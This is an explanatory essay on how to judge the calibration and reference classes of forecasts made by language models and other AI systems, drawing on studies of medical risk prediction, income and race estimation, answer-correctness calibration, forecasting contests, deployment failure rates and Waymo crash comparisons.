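Wording can affect a model's answers even when the information is identical, as with "an 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of failure". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing outcomes as losses raised the risk that models assigned. With conversational prompts, switching between gain and loss wording changed the type of recommendation in 34% of comparisons. Putting the probabilities into one standard form cut this to about 7%, roughly the rate of change between two runs with the same wording.

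Examples in a prompt may also suggest a base rate. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict from other questionnaire scores whether Chinese students would reach the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. Some prompts included example students, half of whom reached it. The actual share was 16% among first-year students, 24% among second-years and 28% among third-years, so a model that took its base rate from the examples would start far too high. The study didn't isolate this effect, but an evaluator should treat the model, its settings and the exact prompt together as the forecaster, because a good record with one prompt is only indirect evidence about another.

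### Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated samples

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can ask a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities the model gives to the answers "A" and "B". The researcher can also ask the model to write a probability, or run the prompt many times and count how many replies predict the outcome. These methods can give very different results for the same person.

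Cruz and colleagues compared the first two methods on 17 models. The models used ten facts about each of 160,000 Americans, such as age, education and occupation, to estimate whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows three models trained to follow instructions and a conventional model built on 1.5 million other survey answers.

| Model | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated numbers | Discrimination, token probabilities | Discrimination, stated numbers |
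|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 points | 5 points | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 points | 11 points | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 points | 25 points | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Conventional model | 0 points | – | 0.90 | – |

The instruction-trained models often gave token probabilities near 0 or 100%. That suits an exam question with one right answer, but people who share the same ten facts can have different incomes. The same models without instruction training erred the other way, giving nearly everyone a probability around 50%. At least one model was well calibrated on each of five survey tasks, but it was a different model each time.

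Another complication is that a model's token probabilities can move close to 0 or 1 when it writes out its reasoning before answering. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When the model answered immediately, its token probabilities varied between patients. When it reasoned first, it gave at least 99.98% to one of the two answers for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict that the answer repeated.

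Stated probabilities are less extreme but coarse. When the same model answered without reasoning, seven values made up 75% of the risks it stated, so large groups of patients received the same estimate.

Repeated sampling mostly measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, not how uncertain the patient's future is. If a model always predicts the likelier outcome, a patient with a 30% risk of death will get "survives" in every run, and the estimated risk will be 0%. Jang and colleagues describe a patient for whom one run listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. The share of ten runs predicting death had a calibration error of 24 points for gpt-oss-120b and 58 points for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Telling the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes reduced the errors only to 21 and 57 points.

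Sampling can work well if the model generates outcomes about as often as they occur. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025) describes ETHOS, a model of medical records that generates 100 possible futures for each patient and estimates the risk of an outcome as the share of futures in which it happens. Its forecasts of death in hospital were well calibrated. But 100 futures are too few to estimate the risk of rare events, since a patient with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of 0% more than a third of the time.

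Language models can also change their answers from one call to the next. When Yang and colleagues repeated their calls for 2,258 third-year students, a GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 24% of the students and a Gemini model for 1.5%. In a smaller test, setting the GPT model's randomness to zero did not clearly remove the inconsistency. Höltgen notes that it is hard to treat a human forecaster as a stable mathematical function, and the same is true of some language models.

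### Language-model forecasts for real people

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested models on 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. The median calibration error was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cruz and colleagues had mostly found overconfidence, but here the forecasts for a task often erred in the same direction, either too high or too low, as if the models ranked cases roughly correctly but had the wrong base rate.

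A model's success on one task was also weak evidence that it would do well on another. Ren and colleagues had the models predict many facts about the people in each dataset, and the choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's discrimination. A hospital that has tested a model on readmissions has therefore learned little about how well it predicts deaths. The model's own predictions of how well it would do were also unreliable.

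A more demanding test is whether a model beats a forecaster who gives everyone the base rate. The last column of the table is calculated from each group's outcome rate.

| People and outcome | Forecasts | Outcome rate | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans earning over $50,000 | GPT-4o mini, token probabilities | 37% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Americans earning over $50,000 | GPT-4o mini, stated numbers | 37% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
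| Intensive-care patients dying in hospital | GPT-5.1, stated numbers | 14% | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| Intensive-care patients developing sepsis within six hours | GPT-5.1, stated numbers | 4% | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Patients losing blood supply to part of the brain after a haemorrhage | A language model, first phase of care | about 30% | 0.187 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities ranked people's incomes well but scored no better than the base rate. The sepsis forecasts were far worse than the base rate, off by an average of 16 points for an outcome that affected 4% of patients.

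The figures for brain haemorrhage come from *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. In the first phase of care, the forecasts were about right on average but somewhat too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.81. By the third phase, the slope was 0.97 but the forecasts were slightly too high. Medical articles often put the rate of delayed cerebral ischemia at around 30%, so the model may have learned a base rate from its training text that happened to suit these patients.

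Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested an open model that reads a patient's record and gives a probability without writing any text. At a Boston hospital, it ranked patients' risk of dying in hospital with a discrimination of 0.93, about as well as a conventional model trained on up to 1,000 local patients. But its average forecast was 31%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. The model was well calibrated on medical exam questions, but that calibration did not carry over to patients. It might also rank patients less well elsewhere, because its developers had adapted it using notes from the same hospital's database.

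Recalibrating the intercept and slope on 50 local patients cut the calibration error from 29 points to about 3. Fifty such patients would include only one or two deaths, so the correction could do little more than lower every forecast. The remaining error was still larger than the death rate. With more patients, it fell to 0.7 points. The model adds a ranking of patients to the information in the local death rate.

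Correcting forecasts by adjusting their intercept and slope can make them less useful. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia, and their raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 100%. The adjustment moved these probabilities into a narrow range, and for gastric cancer and leukaemia the adjusted forecasts were worse for making treatment decisions than the raw ones. More flexible corrections did better.

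Small overall errors can also hide errors in groups that matter. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) estimated voters' race from their names. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities had a calibration error of 16 points, compared with 10 for a standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. A small statistical model trained on a language model's labels had an error of only 3 points. But when the researcher used the small model to estimate racial gaps, the intervals contained the true gap in only five of 12 cases for turnout and income, and in none of the six for party registration.

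The evidence is thinner for reoffending. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to predict which defendants in a sentencing study would reoffend. Its predictions explained nothing beyond what the recorded facts did, and those facts also predicted reoffending poorly. This result gives a court no reason to prefer a language model's estimate to a printed Static-99R rate.

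Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may rank people better. But no model can work out a hospital's death rate from one patient's record. Someone has to put the rate in the prompt or correct the forecasts afterwards.

### The chance that an answer is right

A language model's own answers can also form a reference class. A company that wants to flag doubtful answers needs a probability that each one is correct, and it can check those probabilities against answers it has marked right or wrong. In 2024 Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to this problem, correcting the probabilities within each topic.

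Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that forecasts can look well calibrated within a topic but be miscalibrated for groups of answers inside it. They took 87 answers about computer security to which a topic-corrected method had given a 70–80% chance of being right. The average forecast was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But in 34 cases the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and only half of those answers were right, compared with 91% of the other 53.

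They therefore added groups based on the reasoning. A second language model answers yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step. The usual multicalibration procedure then corrects the probabilities for both kinds of group. The table gives Brier scores for new answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, to four sets of exam and trivia questions.

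| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four question sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topic groups alone and nearly as well as both together. The method requires that some features of the written reasoning correlate with errors, but the reasoning need not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The method also needs marked answers that resemble the ones people will ask for, and each version worked best on the question set used to build it.

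These probabilities are different from a patient's risk. If a doctor asks whether a smoker under 60 will have a stroke and the model answers "no", that answer will be right for 85% of such patients. If the model instead answers "15%", the evaluator again has to count strokes among similar patients to check the answer.

### What a forecasting contest shows about one forecast

Some events, such as the passage of a particular law this year, have no obvious group of similar cases. Forecasting contests score forecasts of these events by pooling many unlike questions, so the set of questions becomes the reference class. Organisers favour questions that will have a clear answer soon, so a forecaster's average score describes performance on questions of that kind.

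The forecasting site Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with AI bots. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that. Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. A 20-point lead is like giving 61% to the actual outcome when the other side gave 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

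After this tie, there is no reason to expect the professionals to be more accurate than the bot team on another batch of similar questions. If the bot team gives an event a 30% chance, and the question resembles those in the contest, the tie supports taking that estimate as seriously as a 30% from the professionals. The tie is not evidence that 30% is the right number for this event, and the two teams may disagree widely about it. The teams could also tie on average if the bots led by 10 points on half of the questions and trailed by 10 points on the other half.

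The mix of questions affects the size of the gap. If both teams were almost certain and correct on 90 questions out of 100, a 20-point lead on the other ten would shrink to 2 points overall. Contests are also a poor test of small probabilities, which take hundreds of similar forecasts to check. A good contest record is therefore weak evidence that a 1% forecast of serious failure in a software deployment is accurate.

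### The denominator for a deployment

A company that already runs an AI system can count failures, but it still has to choose what to divide them by. Suppose a company has recorded 100 serious failures in 1,000,000 conversations, and 80 of the failures happened in 10,000 long *agent sessions*, in which the system carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending emails. A new customer plans to run 500 such sessions.

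| Reference class | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate | Expected failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Long agent sessions | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 4 |
| All other conversations | 990,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.01 |

The customer's chance of seeing at least one failure is about 5% at the pooled rate and about 98% at the session rate. The pooled rate is perfectly calibrated across the company's million conversations, but it is the wrong rate for this customer's intended use.

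A Brier score would hardly reveal the problem, because a forecaster who gives every conversation a 0.01% chance of failure scores only 0.6% worse than one who uses separate rates for agent sessions and other conversations. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster with separate rates does 31% better. For rare failures, an evaluator should compare the expected and actual numbers of failures in the groups that customers care about.

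A failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per conversation or per action. Suppose an agent session averages 200 actions and any other conversation averages two. If agent sessions fail about 400 times as often per conversation, they fail only about four times as often per action. The company could accurately publish either comparison. The customer needs the rate in the unit that fits their plans. If their sessions will be twice as long as average, for example, the per-action rate predicts twice as many failures per session.

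The session rate may still come from too broad a class. If 60 of the 80 failures came from 1,000 sessions in which the system could delete files, the rate was 6% in those sessions and about 0.2% in the other 9,000. The customer should then expect 30 failures with file deletion switched on and about one with it switched off. The customer can choose between these classes by changing a setting, whereas a patient who smokes can change class only slowly.

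### Waymo and "comparable human drivers"

Driverless taxis have a crash record that can be counted. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

"Comparable" refers to how the human miles were chosen. An earlier analysis by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), matched the human figures to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and driving locations. Because it matched only driving conditions, the human figures include tired, drunk and distracted drivers.

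An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a driverless service has 0.72 injury crashes per million miles.

| Human drivers in the comparison | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Same streets in the same cities | 4.0 | 82% |
| The densest city-centre streets only | 6.0 | 88% |
| Sober, attentive drivers on the same streets | 2.9 | 75% |
| All roads in the same cities, including freeways | 2.4 | 70% |
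| All roads in the country | 1.8 | 60% |

Every figure in the last column comes from the same driverless record. A city council deciding whether to allow the service would want the row for the same streets, because the service would replace ordinary drivers there. A passenger choosing between the service and a careful friend would want the row for sober, attentive drivers.

Crash rates also have to be weighted by city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in city A and two in city B, and driverless cars have 1.5 and 0.2. If driverless cars drive 80% of their miles in A and humans drive 80% of theirs in B, comparing the two overall rates gives a reduction of 56%. Weighting the human rates by where the driverless cars drive gives 76%, which lies between the true reductions of 75% in A and 90% in B. Comparing the overall rates is the same error as in Hamill and Juras's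 example of two islands.

The result also depends on which crashes the analyst counts. In 56.7 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but for some other types of crash the difference was not clear. In an earlier Waymo analysis of 7.1 million miles, the reduction was at least 80% for crashes with a reported injury and a little over half for all crashes reported to the police. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so a benchmark built from police records can make them look safer than they are unless the analyst corrects for this.

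Deaths are too rare to estimate with the same precision. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve about three deaths. At that rate, there would be no deaths about one time in 25 by chance. The 82% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to fatal crashes.

It doesn't apply to every future mile either. Fortune reports that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after several of its cars entered a freeway construction closure. The relevant class for the service that continued is driving on city streets. If the cars return to freeways, an evaluator should compare them with people driving on freeways.

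### Systems with no past cases

A first-of-its-kind system has no record in the relevant reference class, but an evaluator can test the forecasting method on systems that do. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested language models' estimates of how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For two of its three benchmarks, it hid one agent's overall success rate and had the models estimate it from descriptions and results of the other agents. The estimates had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, was off by an average of 10.8 points on one benchmark.

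This is good evidence about the next agent of a similar kind on the same tests. It is weaker evidence about an agent with abilities the others lacked, and weaker still about real attacks, where defenders respond and nobody records every attempt.

The evaluator can also work out what a forecast implies for cases that have a record. Suppose the developer of a new agent forecasts a 1% chance of at least one serious failure in a customer's 500 sessions over a year. That implies a failure rate of about 0.002% per session, which matches the rate for ordinary conversations in the earlier example and is 400 times lower than the rate for past agent sessions. The developer may have a good reason for the lower rate, such as a safeguard that blocks the usual cause of failure, and the evaluator can test the safeguard directly.

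Early use provides the first direct count of failures. If a trial of 500 sessions has none, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. This makes the old session rate of 0.8% implausible, but showing that the rate is below 0.002% would take about 150,000 sessions without a failure. A developer can start with a few customers and low-stakes tasks and extend the system's permissions as failure-free sessions accumulate. Each extension changes the reference class, so failure-free sessions in which the system could not delete files provide little evidence about sessions in which it can.
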